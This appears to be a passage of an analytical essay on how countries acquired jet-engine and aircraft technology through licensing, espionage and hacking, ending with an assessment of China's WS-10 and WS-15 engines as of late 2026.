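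Critics of co-production often cite Japan's F-2 fighter. In the 1980s Japan wanted to design its own fighter, but under American pressure it agreed in 1988 to base it on the F-16. The United States withheld the source code of the F-16's flight control software, so Japanese engineers wrote their own. Mitsubishi designed a larger wing from composite materials, and wing cracks in testing helped delay the programme. The F-2 first flew in 1995 and entered service in 2000. Each aircraft cost about 12 billion yen, several times the price of an F-16, and Japan cut its order from 130 to 94.

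The F-2's high price does not show that Japan learned little. Each aircraft was expensive partly because Japan spread the development costs over fewer than 100 of them and American firms received a share of the work. Japan also had something to teach by then, since Lockheed made some of the composite wing sections with Mitsubishi's methods. The engine is a better example of what licences had failed to provide. The F-2 uses the General Electric F110, which the Japanese firm IHI built under licence, because Japan had no engine of its own in that class after some 40 years of making American ones. IHI delivered a prototype of comparable power, the XF9, in 2018, but Japan had also spent decades on its own engine research by then, so licensed production alone does not explain it.

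### What sellers will part with

To explain why some knowledge is for sale, Hall and Johnson divide what a manufacturer knows into general skills shared across the industry, knowledge specific to one product, and knowledge specific to the firm. Product knowledge covers the drawings, tools and solved problems of a particular aircraft. Firms sell it fairly readily because a competitor making the same product would rediscover it anyway, and because it can be passed on in documents and tooling. Firm knowledge gives a company its edge on every product it makes, and Hall and Johnson found that firms were very reluctant to share it. Their examples are thin-wall casting and metallurgical techniques, which are close to what a turbine blade requires. General skills are often the most expensive to pass on, because the seller must in effect train people in a profession.

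The theory fits the Chinese cases reasonably well. Rolls-Royce sold the tools and training for the Spey when the engine was nearing the end of its career. The company's 1996 joint factory in Xian made nozzle guide vanes, which steer the hot gas onto the turbine blades, and blades for the low-pressure turbine, where the gas has already cooled. Cheung and colleagues' list of parts doesn't include high-pressure blades, which are the hardest to make.

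Airliners follow the same pattern on a larger scale. Boeing has trained Chinese staff since 1993, and every Boeing airliner contains parts made in China, including tail sections and wing panels. In return for orders, the Chinese industry learned to make large parts to Western standards, which helped it develop the C919, a single-aisle airliner that first flew in 2017. But Cheung and colleagues put the C919's technology 10 to 15 years behind the newest Airbus and Boeing equivalents, and its engines came from a Western supplier. In its earlier airliner, the Y-10 of the 1980s, China tried to reverse engineer the Boeing 707 without such help, and the plane failed commercially.

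India's state-owned manufacturer, Hindustan Aeronautics, has built foreign engines under licence for decades. But the Kaveri, a fighter engine that India began developing in the 1980s, never produced enough thrust for the Tejas fighter, which flies with a GE engine instead. India is now negotiating for the knowledge that sellers guard most closely. A joint project with the United States on jet engine technology stalled in 2019. Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of procurement, said the two sides could not agree on which exportable technology would be useful to India, and that American export controls had been an obstacle.

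In June 2023 GE and Hindustan Aeronautics agreed in principle to make GE's F414 engine in India for a larger version of the Tejas fighter. Indian officials spoke of transferring about 80 percent of the technology by value, but late in 2025 the companies were still negotiating the contract. Measuring a transfer by value can mislead a buyer, because an engine has thousands of casings, pipes and brackets that a competent factory can learn to make, and the remaining fifth could include the hot section's alloys, castings and coatings.

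The French engine maker Safran has offered India a different arrangement. In August 2025 India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, announced that India would work with Safran on an engine for its planned stealth fighter. Indian officials described the project as joint development with full transfer of technology. If Safran keeps to those terms, Indian engineers will help choose the engine's shapes and materials, which they could not do under a licence to build a finished engine. Safran has commercial reasons to agree. Its own fighter engine, the M88, went into production nearly 30 years ago, and India would share the cost of a more powerful one.

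## What did spies, recruited engineers and hackers obtain?

Sellers usually held back the knowledge that gave them their lead, and rival governments have repeatedly tried to steal it. Court files and leaked intelligence papers show fairly well what Soviet and Chinese agents took from Western aircraft and engine makers, but it is much harder to find out whether the stolen material ended up in a working product.

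### The KGB's shopping list

In 1970 the Soviet leadership created a branch of the KGB, Directorate T, to collect Western science and technology. Its collectors abroad belonged to a service called Line X. France learned how large the effort was from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated the incoming material. French intelligence code-named him "Farewell" and in 1981 began sharing his cache of about 4,000 photographed documents with the United States.

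In *The Farewell Dossier*, Weiss describes reading the Farewell documents while he was an official of the US National Security Council. They named more than 200 Line X officers, and Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of the requests it received. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997), the requests came from a commission just below the Politburo, which drew up lists of wanted items with equipment from GE, Boeing and Lockheed near the top. The Soviet Union spent about $1.4 billion a year on the programme and claimed in its own documents that 5,000 military systems a year benefited.

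Those figures come from organisations that had to justify their budgets. A request counted as met when a document or sample reached Moscow, and a "benefit" could range from a radar to a steel recipe. Weiss also reports that Soviet managers struggled to turn laboratory results into products and had poor quality control. Computers and microelectronics were major targets, yet the Soviet Union trailed the West in these fields by more than a decade in the early 1970s, and Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser later put the gap at 15 years. Theft did not close the gap, though it may have kept it from growing further.

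According to Weiss, a Soviet visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples, much like the story about soft-soled shoes at the Rolls-Royce works. Weiss's story is more credible than the British one because he was working on technology transfer at the time, but metal from the factory floor would have revealed little more at Boeing than at Rolls-Royce. In a much more ambitious attempt to get help from American firms, the Soviet Union offered in 1973 to buy 50 Lockheed transports if the company would build and equip an "aircraft city" on Soviet territory. It made Boeing a similar offer. Weiss thought the aim was to extract technical data by playing the two companies off against each other.

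Once the Americans knew which technology Moscow wanted, they could also tamper with what it received. In January 1982 Weiss proposed supplying Line X with products that would look genuine and fail later. By his account, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and the Pentagon planted misleading information about stealth and tactical aircraft. He is not a neutral judge of his own idea, and his claim that Moscow never noticed is hard to check. Still, anyone who uses stolen drawings risks being misled, because they cannot ask the designer whether a number is right. Only engineers who could nearly have done the design themselves are likely to spot a subtle error.

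### Concorde and the Tu-144

Soviet agents were spying on Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, before Directorate T existed. In 1965 French police arrested Sergei Pavlov, who ran the Paris office of the Soviet airline Aeroflot, with papers on Concorde's brakes, landing gear and airframe. In 1977 they arrested Sergei Fabiew, whose network had reportedly obtained plans of the Concorde prototype in the 1960s. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 looked so much like Concorde that Western newspapers called it "Concordski". It first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde.

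Much of the resemblance arose because both teams were designing for the same task. A long, thin triangular wing has low drag at twice the speed of sound and can still lift the aircraft at landing speed if the pilot holds the nose high. At that angle the nose blocks the pilot's view, so both teams made it droop. Concorde's general shape was also public well before either prototype flew.

The aircraft differed more in the parts that were hard to design. The Tu-144 prototype had its four engines side by side under the fuselage, while Concorde's were in two separate pairs under the wings. Concorde used turbojets, and the Tu-144 used turbofans from Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose plant had earlier employed the deported Germans. At twice the speed of sound, about 590 metres a second, a turbofan's slower exhaust is only a little faster than the aircraft, so it produces little thrust. Kuznetsov's engines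 therefore needed their afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust, for the whole cruise, while Concorde needed its afterburners only to take off and to accelerate through the speed of sound. As a result, the first production Tu-144s had roughly half of Concorde's range.

Tupolev also redesigned the Tu-144 heavily after the prototype, giving it a new wing, engines further apart and small retractable wings behind the cockpit. He would hardly have needed to do this if he had had a complete, proven design and been able to follow it. The Tu-144 made only 55 passenger flights for Aeroflot, between November 1977 and June 1978. Around that time, Soviet officials reportedly asked the British firm Lucas, which had worked on Concorde's engine controls, for help with the Tu-144's engine controls.

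The stolen papers may have saved work on parts such as brakes and may have reassured Tupolev's team that its general layout was sound. But they dated from early in Concorde's development, before British and French engineers had solved many of its problems. The Tu-144's main weakness was its engines, and there is no good evidence that spying improved them.

### Xu Yanjun and GE's fan

The best-documented attempt to steal technology from an engine maker led to the prosecution of Xu Yanjun in an American court. Xu was a deputy division director in the Jiangsu province branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. *United States v. Xu* (2024), the Sixth Circuit's appeal judgment, describes how he went about this from 2013 onwards.

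Xu used aliases, most often "Qu Hui", supposedly an official of a provincial science association. He and his colleagues invited foreign aviation experts, usually people with ties to China, to lecture there for a fee plus travel costs. The targets included an engineer at Honeywell and project managers at Safran and Boeing. Chinese aviation specialists told Xu what information they wanted, met the guests, and then assessed the results to decide what to ask for next. Xu's colleagues hacked or copied computers that the guests left in their hotel rooms during dinner, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*.

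In March 2017 an official at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics contacted a GE engineer through LinkedIn. The engineer worked on GE's fan module, which consists of the engine's fan and the casing around it, both made from composite materials that are durable and lighter than metal. The casing has to catch a blade if one breaks off at full speed, so the lighter design took decades of testing to make safe.

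Before he left for China, the engineer copied five export-controlled GE training documents to his personal computer without permission. He gave his talk in Nanjing, met "Qu Hui" and received $3,500. The FBI interviewed him that November, and he agreed to deal with Xu under its direction. Xu asked him for documents and a list of the files on his work computer, then arranged to meet him in Belgium, where police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018. Xu was carrying blank memory cards, an empty hard drive and $7,000 in envelopes. Investigators also recovered a photo of handwritten questions and a diagram about the fan blades.

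A jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu on all four counts on 5 November 2021, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years in November 2022. The appeal court upheld the convictions and sentence in July 2024, but Xu served only about six and a half years. President Biden granted him clemency on 22 November 2024 as part of an exchange for three Americans held in China (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024, *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*).

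Xu is known to have obtained little from GE. The engineer's talk included details of GE engines, and later, with GE's agreement, he sent a two-page document and the list of files. If his laptop was among those that Xu's colleagues copied, they may also have the five training documents. The Justice Department said when Xu was convicted, and again when he was sentenced, that no other company in the world had managed to duplicate GE's fan.

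In sentencing Xu, the judge used a loss of $50 million. This was an estimate of what GE would lose if a Chinese rival captured 1 percent of its commercial engine business for a single year, not a measure of damage done. Xu's lawyers called any such loss speculative, but the appeal court accepted the figure as a conservative estimate of the harm Xu intended.

### Xiaoqing Zheng and the turbine seals

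Xiaoqing Zheng was an insider with his own business plan. He studied aircraft engine design in China, became an American citizen in 2004 and joined GE's power division in Schenectady, New York, in 2008. He specialised in seals, which keep gas or steam from leaking past a turbine's moving parts. One type, the brush seal, has a ring of fine metal bristles. The division made turbines for generating electricity, but similar seals also work in aircraft engines.

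In 2016 Zheng told GE that he and his brothers had a small aviation parts company in China. GE's lawyers allowed this on the condition that he use no GE property or processes. In late 2017 GE found encrypted files on his work computer and began monitoring it. On 5 July 2018 he hid about 40 files inside a digital photograph of a sunset and emailed it to himself. He admitted to the FBI that he had taken GE material this way before.

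A jury convicted Zheng only of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, after a trial that ended on 31 March 2022. It acquitted him of four other counts and could not agree on the rest, according to the Justice Department. In January 2023 he was sentenced to 24 months in prison and fined $7,500 (Justice Department, *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage*). An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2024.

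The Justice Department's 2019 indictment, *United States of America v. Zheng Xiaoqing and Zhang Zhaoxi*, describes in unusual detail what happened to stolen files after they left GE. Its claims are allegations, and the jury did not convict on all the charges. Prosecutors said that in 2017 Zheng sent his business partner Zhang Zhaoxi a drawing of a GE brush seal, GE's method for manufacturing such seals, material specifications and designs for the rigs that test them, which together were nearly everything GE could put on paper about the part.

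The partners still could not make a good seal. Zheng had told Zhang in 2016 that they would need a large electron-beam welder, a wire-cutting machine and a heat-treatment furnace. In July 2017 he hesitated to take sample seals to China, because people there would realise that a company with no equipment or staff could not have made them. That December Zhang sent him photographs of a brush seal made in China, and Zheng replied that it was not up to standard. In 2018 Zheng told the FBI that his Chinese companies had received government grants but were not yet profitable. The partners had little time and were starting nearly from scratch, so their failure is weaker evidence of what an established Chinese engine factory could have done with the same files.

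### What the hackers took

Hackers can take much more than a spy can carry. The most quoted figure, 50 terabytes, is an estimate from US National Security Agency slides that Edward Snowden leaked and the German magazine Der Spiegel published in 2015. It covers a series of intrusions into American defence networks that took personnel records, passwords and refuelling schedules as well as data on the F-35, the American stealth fighter, though it is often described as the amount China stole on the F-35 alone. Press reports in 2009 had put the F-35 theft at several terabytes.

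The slides list sensitive F-35 material, including the radar's design and engine schematics showing how the exhaust is cooled. A Chinese stealth fighter that resembles the F-35, the FC-31, first flew in 2012, and its makers may well have used stolen data to choose its shape or layout. But the FC-31 prototype flew with two Russian engines, each much smaller than the F-35's single, very powerful one. The schematics did not give China a comparable engine in time for that aircraft.

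From 2008 to 2014, Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman who lived partly in Canada, helped two hackers in China find what they needed in large amounts of data. He told them which people, companies and technologies to target and translated the stolen files. The theft included about 630,000 files (65 gigabytes) on Boeing's C-17 military transport, as well as data on the F-22 and F-35. Canadian police arrested Su in 2014. He pleaded guilty in the United States in March 2016 and was sentenced to 46 months in prison that July.

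In January 2013 China flew the Y-20, a transport that looks much like the C-17. The Y-20 programme had begun before the C-17 theft, and Su's guilty plea established that he had conspired to steal the data, but not that the Y-20's designers used it. The first Y-20s flew with an old type of Russian engine.

China's C919 airliner uses an engine from CFM, a joint company of GE and Safran, and China is developing its own replacement. In October 2018 American prosecutors charged ten people with hacking companies that made parts for such an engine, mainly between 2010 and 2015. Two of them, Zha Rong and Chai Meng, were Ministry of State Security officers whom Fortune (2018) identified as a division director and a section chief. The appeal judges in Xu's case named both men as colleagues who had helped him recruit visiting experts, so the same office was running both the visiting experts and the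 hackers.

Recruiting insiders and hacking also supported each other. In 2013 Xu had an employee at a French engine maker's Chinese plant put malware on a visiting French colleague's computer, hoping to reach the company's network in France. Evidence at his trial covered the installation, his order to destroy the malware and his monitoring of the cover-up. It did not establish which engine designs, if any, he obtained.

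The American security firm CrowdStrike argued in 2019 that China's planned engine for the C919 airliner had probably benefited from the hacking, and pointed to similarities with the CFM engine in size and fan blades. This is weak evidence, since two engines built to power the same airliner will be about the same size. Theft probably helped with some parts, but the C919 still used the CFM engine when it entered service in 2023.

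### Why spies wanted people as well as drawings

Xu wanted to know how GE developed its fan blades, which a rival could not learn by buying a blade and measuring it, because a finished blade does not show how earlier versions failed. The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America vs. Yanjun Xu* (2018), attributes GE's lead to "costly trial and error testing" and to knowledge of how to test blades and casings. In January 2018 Xu asked for "system specification, design process", meaning how engineers apply research data to a production engine. The two-page GE document that the FBI let him have concerned the analysis of whether a casing would contain a broken blade.

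After reading it, Xu wanted the engineer to spend time with experts in China for a "more precise connection", and he sent a list of technical questions. An engineer can answer questions that a document's writer didn't expect, such as which of a thousand files matters or why a test failed. Zheng's partner needed this kind of help too, and asked how to interpret the brush seal drawings. A week after receiving them, he asked for drawings of the test machine.

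Files can also be hard to open. The GE engineer warned Xu that some of the documents on his list worked only with special software connected to GE's network, and Xu asked whether that meant he could not view them in China. He still kept asking for the files and said anything related to design would do.

Human sources also have limits. Zheng knew seals thoroughly, but his companies also needed welders, furnace operators and suppliers. Xu's university talks lasted only a day or so, while Soviet graduates worked beside German engineers at Kuibyshev for years.

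### Does industrial espionage pay?

Some of the best evidence that industrial espionage benefits the country doing it comes from East Germany. The Stasi, its secret police, ran a large network of informants in the West, and a database of what they sent home survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the database to compare the flow of stolen information with changes in total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

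The database lists 189,725 pieces of information that 2,968 informants supplied between 1968 and 1989, with keywords for each piece. The researchers matched the most common keywords to 16 industries and so assigned 151,627 of the pieces to an industry. They then tested whether East German industries that received more information narrowed their productivity gap with West Germany over the following years. They controlled for each industry's initial gap and for research in both countries, which they estimated from patents.

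One objection is that the Stasi may have spied hardest for industries that the state was already favouring with money and staff. To address this, the researchers either counted only information from informants already active in 1970 or used cases where an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Neither should depend much on an industry's later prospects, and both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the simple comparison. The stolen information also had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as expected if it helped only East Germany.

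They concluded that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as productivity about 15 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and values the gain at roughly 10 billion euros a year. Most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality items, and industries already close to the West German level gained most. Both findings fit the idea of absorptive capacity.

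Spying did not close the gap with West Germany, however. In an earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) estimated that West Germany's productivity lead in electronics, the Stasi's main target, was 416 percent in 1989 and would have been 562 percent without espionage. They also found that East German industries did less research of their own when they received more stolen information. The historian Kristie Macrakis, who worked from Stasi files, had judged the whole effort a failure for a similar reason, arguing that secrecy stifled East German science. The productivity figures suggest that the gains outweighed the harm to East German research, at least until 1989.

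*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examines 164 publicly known incidents of espionage against American firms. Revenue and research spending fell by about 40 percent within five years at firms where spies succeeded, while firms where spies failed showed no such fall. It found no evidence that China gained world market share in the affected industries. The damage was greatest in industries that spend relatively little on research, where stolen technology stays current for longer. Jet engine makers spend heavily on research, so the average loss may overstate what a company like GE would suffer.

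The East German study does not cover engines because the researchers left out items on aerospace and military technology. They had no matching production figures for these items, and East Germany had closed its aircraft industry in 1961. Productivity is also an average across thousands of products. A chemical plant raises its productivity at once when it uses a stolen process to waste a little less raw material, but an engine factory with better drawings gains little until its turbine blades last long enough to use.

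## Why did China's fighter engines lag for decades, and has it caught up?

China has sought jet engine technology by licensing the Rolls-Royce Spey, buying hundreds of Russian engines, copying the Su-27 fighter beyond what its licence allowed, and using agents and hackers to target Western engine makers. Yet for about thirty years its own fighter engines wore out too quickly to rely on. New Chinese fighters now fly on Chinese engines, but the most advanced of those engines was in development for more than two decades before it flew, and as of December 2026 it is unclear how many squadrons have it.

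### The WS-10

China began developing the WS-10 turbofan in the 1980s to get an engine comparable to those in the American F-15 and F-16. In the 1990s it received the Russian Su-27, which used the AL-31F engine, and Holderness and colleagues report that Chinese engineers reverse engineered the aircraft's technology as a basis for the WS-10. In a 2015 analysis, *Can China break the military aircraft engine bottleneck?*, Fisher counted nearly 30 years of development before the engine reached a useful level of production.

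China had strong reasons to keep developing its own engines. *Jet Engine Development in China* (Collins and Erickson, 2011) describes Russian spare parts and repairs as expensive and late, with manuals that came only in Russian or not at all. Moscow could also veto exports of Chinese aircraft with Russian engines. It held up the sale of the FC-1 light fighter to Pakistan because the aircraft competed with Russia's own MiG-29.

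The first WS-10s appeared in J-11 fighters in 2004, according to StrategyPage's *Chinese Engines Travel A Trail Of Tears* (2014). In 2010 China revealed that the WS-10 would also replace the Russian engine in its J-10 fighter, but shortly afterwards it ordered another 123 Russian engines for the J-10.

Press reports from 2010 suggest why. The WS-10A reportedly needed an overhaul after about 30 hours of flying, while the AL-31 could go about 400. If each fighter flew 150 hours a year, a fleet of 100 twin-engine fighters would need 1,000 engine overhauls a year with the WS-10A and 75 with the AL-31. The 30-hour figure probably describes an early batch, and neither the manufacturer nor the air force confirmed it, but the Russian order shows that the air force could not yet depend on the WS-10A.

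At the end of 2012, Chinese engines powered only about 20 percent of the country's most modern fighters and strike aircraft, according to The Diplomat's *The Long Pole in the Tent* (2012). Engine blades had warped and broken in ground tests, and apparently in flight during hard turns. China left the WS-10 engine out of its main air show, at Zhuhai, that year.

Meanwhile China was learning from the Russian engines it maintained, as Japan's mechanics had learned from overhaul work in the 1950s. In 2010 a Chinese air force overhaul plant used what its staff had learned to develop an upgrade that extended the AL-31F's total service life from 900 to 1,500 hours.

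Good WS-10s arrived in quantity later in the decade. StrategyPage's *China Finally Masters Jet Engines* (2020) reports that by 2019 all new Chinese fighters were entering service with versions of the engine. That is a slight overstatement, since the newest stealth fighters still had Russian engines in late 2018. But it fits a 2011 forecast by the Russian engine maker NPO Saturn, which expected to remain the main engine supplier for the J-10 and the FC-1 through 2019. Saturn had a stake in the answer, but its forecast was closer than that of Collins and Erickson, who had expected China to produce enough reasonably dependable engines within two or three years.

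### The WS-15 and the J-20

The WS-10 was meant only as an interim engine for the J-20, China's first stealth fighter. China began developing the more powerful WS-15 in the 1990s so that a heavy fighter could supercruise, or fly faster than sound without afterburners. Afterburners use fuel quickly, and their heat makes a stealth aircraft easier to detect.

The J-20 first flew in January 2011, long before its intended engine, the WS-15, was ready. In 2015 a WS-15 exploded during a ground test. The National Interest's *Dead Meat*, repeating a South China Morning Post report, names quality control as one of several causes. According to CSIS's *Does China's J-20 Rival Other Stealth Fighters?*, China still announced on 28 September 2017 that the J-20 had officially entered service. Chan's *Why China's first stealth fighter was rushed into service with inferior engines* attributes the haste to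 regional security worries. The stopgap engines reduced the aircraft's manoeuvrability, fuel economy and stealth at supersonic speed.

Chinese officials had expected to show the WS-15 at the Zhuhai air show in November 2018, but the engine failed reliability tests and did not appear. The J-20s that flew there had Russian engines. The South China Morning Post's *China’s new J-20 stealth fighter engine a no-show at Zhuhai air show* quotes a military insider who called it "very embarrassing" that China might have to ask Russia for help.

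The newspaper describes this as a return to Russian engines, because its sources said the first J-20s had a version of the WS-10. But photographs suggest that China tried the WS-10 on a few aircraft while most J-20s kept the Russian engine. In *China's stealth fighter may be getting a new engine*, Lin and Singer identified Russian engines on both the prototypes and the early production aircraft, and a WS-10 on one newly built J-20. Analysts can tell the engines apart by the shape of the exhaust nozzle. A J-20 with Chinese engines made its public debut only at the 2021 Zhuhai show, and at least one J-20 still flew with Russian engines at an air show in August 2022.

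The WS-15 reportedly first flew in March 2022 on a J-20 that carried one new engine and one older one, as is normal in early tests. Chinese social media carried video of a flight with two WS-15s on 28 June 2023. An analyst cited in Chan's *China puts advanced WS-15 engines through J-20 stealth fighter paces* took the censors' failure to remove the footage as near-official confirmation.

### Why good samples did not become reliable engines

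Turbine blades were one of the main obstacles. The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter Has a Fatal Flaw* reports that China had built engines with single-crystal blades in the laboratory, but its mass production of reliable engines was very uneven. Stray grains can form as the metal freezes, especially in blades with complicated cooling passages, and a foundry has to learn which small changes in temperature or mould cause them.

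The best single-crystal alloys also contain rhenium, a rare and expensive metal. Its heavy atoms move slowly through the nickel, which slows creep, but too much rhenium can make the alloy unstable. In 2017 Chinese state media announced that a private company in Chengdu was making world-class blades from a rhenium alloy. Lin and Singer took this as evidence that China had mastered the material and would soon master all the major parts of a fighter. But one company can make excellent blades without the rest of the industry being able to make an excellent engine, and the following year the WS-15 failed its reliability tests.

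Quality control matters because one bad part can destroy an engine. Collins and Erickson report that more than 95 percent of turbine blades from a large factory in Xian were said to meet the required standard by 2011. Scrapping the rest only raises the cost, but a flaw that inspectors miss is a serious danger. An engine has 400 to 500 blades, including those in the compressor. If one blade in a thousand leaves the factory with a hidden flaw, an engine with 450 blades has about a 36 percent chance (1 − 0.999^450) of containing at least one flawed blade.

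Engine parts also need machine tools that China could not make well. A five-axis milling machine moves along three straight lines and turns around two axes, so it can cut a curved blade without a worker repositioning the blade. Machining superalloys takes twice the usual cutting force, and cutting tools may need replacing ten times as often as when machining car parts. Holderness and colleagues found that Chinese aerospace firms still imported the most complex machines from Germany, Japan, Italy and probably South Korea. This dependence cannot explain most of the delay, because China was able to buy the machines. It matters more for the future, since foreign governments could cut off new machines and spare parts. Russia, which imported 80 to 90 percent of its machine tools between 2009 and 2019, has had this problem under sanctions.

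Collins and Erickson describe Chinese engineers calling for closer links between researchers and factories, and for databases to preserve what engineers had learned. Mao's government had scattered defence plants across the country for safety, and Design World lists engine institutes and factories in Shenyang, Xian, Shanghai, Chengdu and other cities. When blade designers rarely meet the people who cast the blades, each group has trouble learning from the other's failures.

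China's engine designers also had few flying hours to learn from. When an engine needs an overhaul after 30 hours, they learn little about what fails after 300. In 2012 many Chinese pilots still flew fewer hours than pilots in countries with more intensive training, partly because hard training wears engines out. GE, Rolls-Royce and Pratt & Whitney could also learn from airliners, which fly much more than fighters. A thousand airliner engines flying nine hours a day accumulate about 3.3 million hours a year, compared with 150,000 for a thousand fighter engines flying 150 hours each.

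### Money and a new company

An often-quoted estimate puts China's spending on jet engines from 2010 to 2015 at about $22 billion. This may reflect planned rather than actual spending, since it is close to the upper end of the plans The Diplomat reported in 2012, which were 100 billion yuan ($16 billion) in the near term and perhaps 150 billion yuan (nearly $24 billion) by 2015. In 2011 the state aircraft group AVIC, which then owned the engine makers, announced only about $1.5 billion for engine research over five years. By comparison, the F135, the engine of the American F-35, cost about $8.4 billion to develop.

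Even on the lower figures, money was no longer the main constraint by the early 2010s, but results still took years to appear. The Japan Times (2016) reported that in January 2016 China's defence ministry acknowledged a "definite gap" between Chinese military technology and that of some developed countries.

That year the government made jet engines and gas turbines a national priority in its five-year plan. In August it moved the engine business out of AVIC into a new state company, the Aero Engine Corporation of China (AECC), which now has 27 units for research, production, testing and repair. Narayanan credits this reorganisation, along with more emphasis on independent research, for much of the recent progress. The improvement of the WS-10 between 2016 and 2021 fits that view, but the effect of the reorganisation is hard to isolate, because by then the engine had been in service for more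 than a decade and the money from the early 2010s had had time to produce new factories and trained workers.

### What is known at the end of 2026

Photographs show that the J-20A, the upgraded single-seat J-20, can fly with the WS-15. In 2024, TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At China’s J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines* clearly showed the new nozzles on a prototype. On 24 January 2026, the manufacturer, Chengdu Aircraft Corporation, released a picture of a J-20A in yellow primer with the same type of nozzles.

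Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026) cited the primer as evidence of series production and dated the start of WS-15 production to 2023, without giving a source. The primer is weak evidence, because the prototype photographed earlier also had it. Chengdu did not say how many J-20As had the engine.

Chinese media coverage is more confident. According to *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S* (Li, 2026), a commentator said on state television on 1 November 2026 that domestic engines let the J-20 sustain supersonic cruising speeds. The commentator did not name the engine, and was discussing the version that debuted in 2021 with the WS-10. On 5 December the portal China.com ran *飞行员：歼-20A坐进去就不想下来 涡扇-15强劲推力揭秘* (2026), under a headline advertising details of the WS-15's powerful thrust in the J-20A.

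Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, examined photographs of two J-20As from an operational brigade rehearsing for the 2026 Zhuhai show and found that both had WS-10-series nozzles. He suggests that the WS-15 may still need development or have problems, or that the air force may consider the latest WS-10 powerful enough. Units that did not come to Zhuhai might have WS-15s, but at least some production J-20As still lack the WS-15, the engine the aircraft was designed for.

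The most recent independent official assessment is the Pentagon's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), published that December. The Pentagon expects "gradual" progress on engines while China resolves the technical barriers that have delayed its projects. It also reports that China's arms imports fell by two-thirds in five years and that the country is making more of its own aircraft engines. Its examples of progress include the WS-20, a large turbofan for the Y-20B transport. Ukraine still supplied the engines for a Chinese trainer. In 2015, the Pentagon described the whole industry as reliant on foreign engines for dependable high performance.

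Two tailless fighter prototypes, which observers call the J-36 and J-50, began flying in December 2024. The Pentagon thinks they could become operational by 2035, according to FlightGlobal. The prototypes are poor evidence of progress in engines, since the J-20 also flew for years on engines that its designers meant to replace. The J-36 has three engines, which is unusual for a fighter. Its designers may not have had an engine powerful enough to use only two, or they may have needed a lot of thrust because the aircraft is very large.

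The service life of Chinese engines is the least certain part of the comparison. Holderness and colleagues, writing when the WS-15 had barely begun flight tests, estimated that Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones. A National Interest article from before those tests put the WS-15's time between overhauls at less than half that of its American counterparts. Both figures are old, and China publishes neither overhaul intervals nor full accident records.

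Some indirect evidence suggests that the WS-10 no longer needs an overhaul every few weeks. China's air force now accepts it in the J-10, which has only one engine, so an engine failure usually means losing the aircraft. The navy has also accepted it in the J-15T, a carrier-based fighter. Lenta.ru's *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили* (2026) reports that the J-15T's Chinese engines have replaced Russian ones. But the war in Ukraine has made Russian supplies less certain, so China may also have accepted a somewhat worse engine to secure its supply.

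### The C919 and its American-French engine

China's civil aircraft industry still depends on foreign engines. Its C919 airliner flies on the LEAP-1C, made by CFM, a joint venture of GE and Safran. Chinese engineers began planning a replacement, the CJ-1000A, before the airliner had flown, and as of 2015 the C919 was due to get a Chinese engine by the mid-2020s. The CJ-1000A was flying on a test aircraft by 2023, but Comac, the C919's maker, kept buying the LEAP.

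In late May 2025 the US government suspended licences to sell engine technology to Comac, soon after China restricted exports of several rare earths, including yttrium, which Western engine makers use in the ceramic coatings on turbine blades. Washington lifted the suspension in early July, after a trade truce, and GE could resume deliveries. The interruption was too short to do lasting damage, but it showed that the C919, years after its first flight, still had no Chinese engine to use instead, at a time when planners had expected one.

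Civil engines are harder to build in one important respect. A fighter engine can be useful if it lasts several hundred hours between overhauls, but an airliner's engine must run for many thousands of hours without being removed and burn little fuel throughout. Airlines can also choose among engine suppliers. By April 2015, airlines and leasing companies had ordered 3,900 CFM engines for Chinese airliners, according to Flight International, and a foreign airline would have little reason to try an unproven alternative. AECC therefore has trouble getting the flying hours that would prove its engine. The likeliest source is domestic passenger flights, which the government can arrange.

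Foreign partners have given the industry some relevant practice. In March 2026 the US House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to Safran about its business with Chinese state companies. One joint venture made parts of the housing around CFM engines, including 8,000 doors for thrust reversers, which turn the exhaust forward to slow a landing aircraft. This work involves precise manufacturing but not the hot section. The committee also objected to the WZ-16, a helicopter engine that Safran developed with AECC. Chinese engineers probably learned more from that project, because they shared in the design. The committee wants tighter restrictions, so its letter stresses the military uses of both projects.

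### A working engine, reliable production and parity

China had a working WS-10 by 2004, when the engine appeared in J-11 fighters, and a working WS-15 by 2022. Judging by which engines the air force chose for new aircraft, China did not mass-produce WS-10s reliable enough to equip its fleet until some time between 2019 and 2021. Those engines may still wear out sooner than Western ones. Nobody outside China has shown that the WS-15 has reached the same stage.

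The table compares these engines with their American counterparts. The WS-15 figures are outside estimates.

| Engine and fighter | Thrust with afterburner (kilonewtons) | In service |
|---|---|---|
| American F110, F-16 | About 125 | Mid-1980s |
| WS-10A, J-11B | About 122 | About 2010, with poor reliability |
| American F119, F-22 | About 156 | 2005 |
| Latest WS-10 versions, J-20 | 142 to 156 | By 2021 |
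| American F135, F-35 | About 191 | 2015 |
| WS-15, J-20A | 160 to 180 | Extent unclear in December 2026 |

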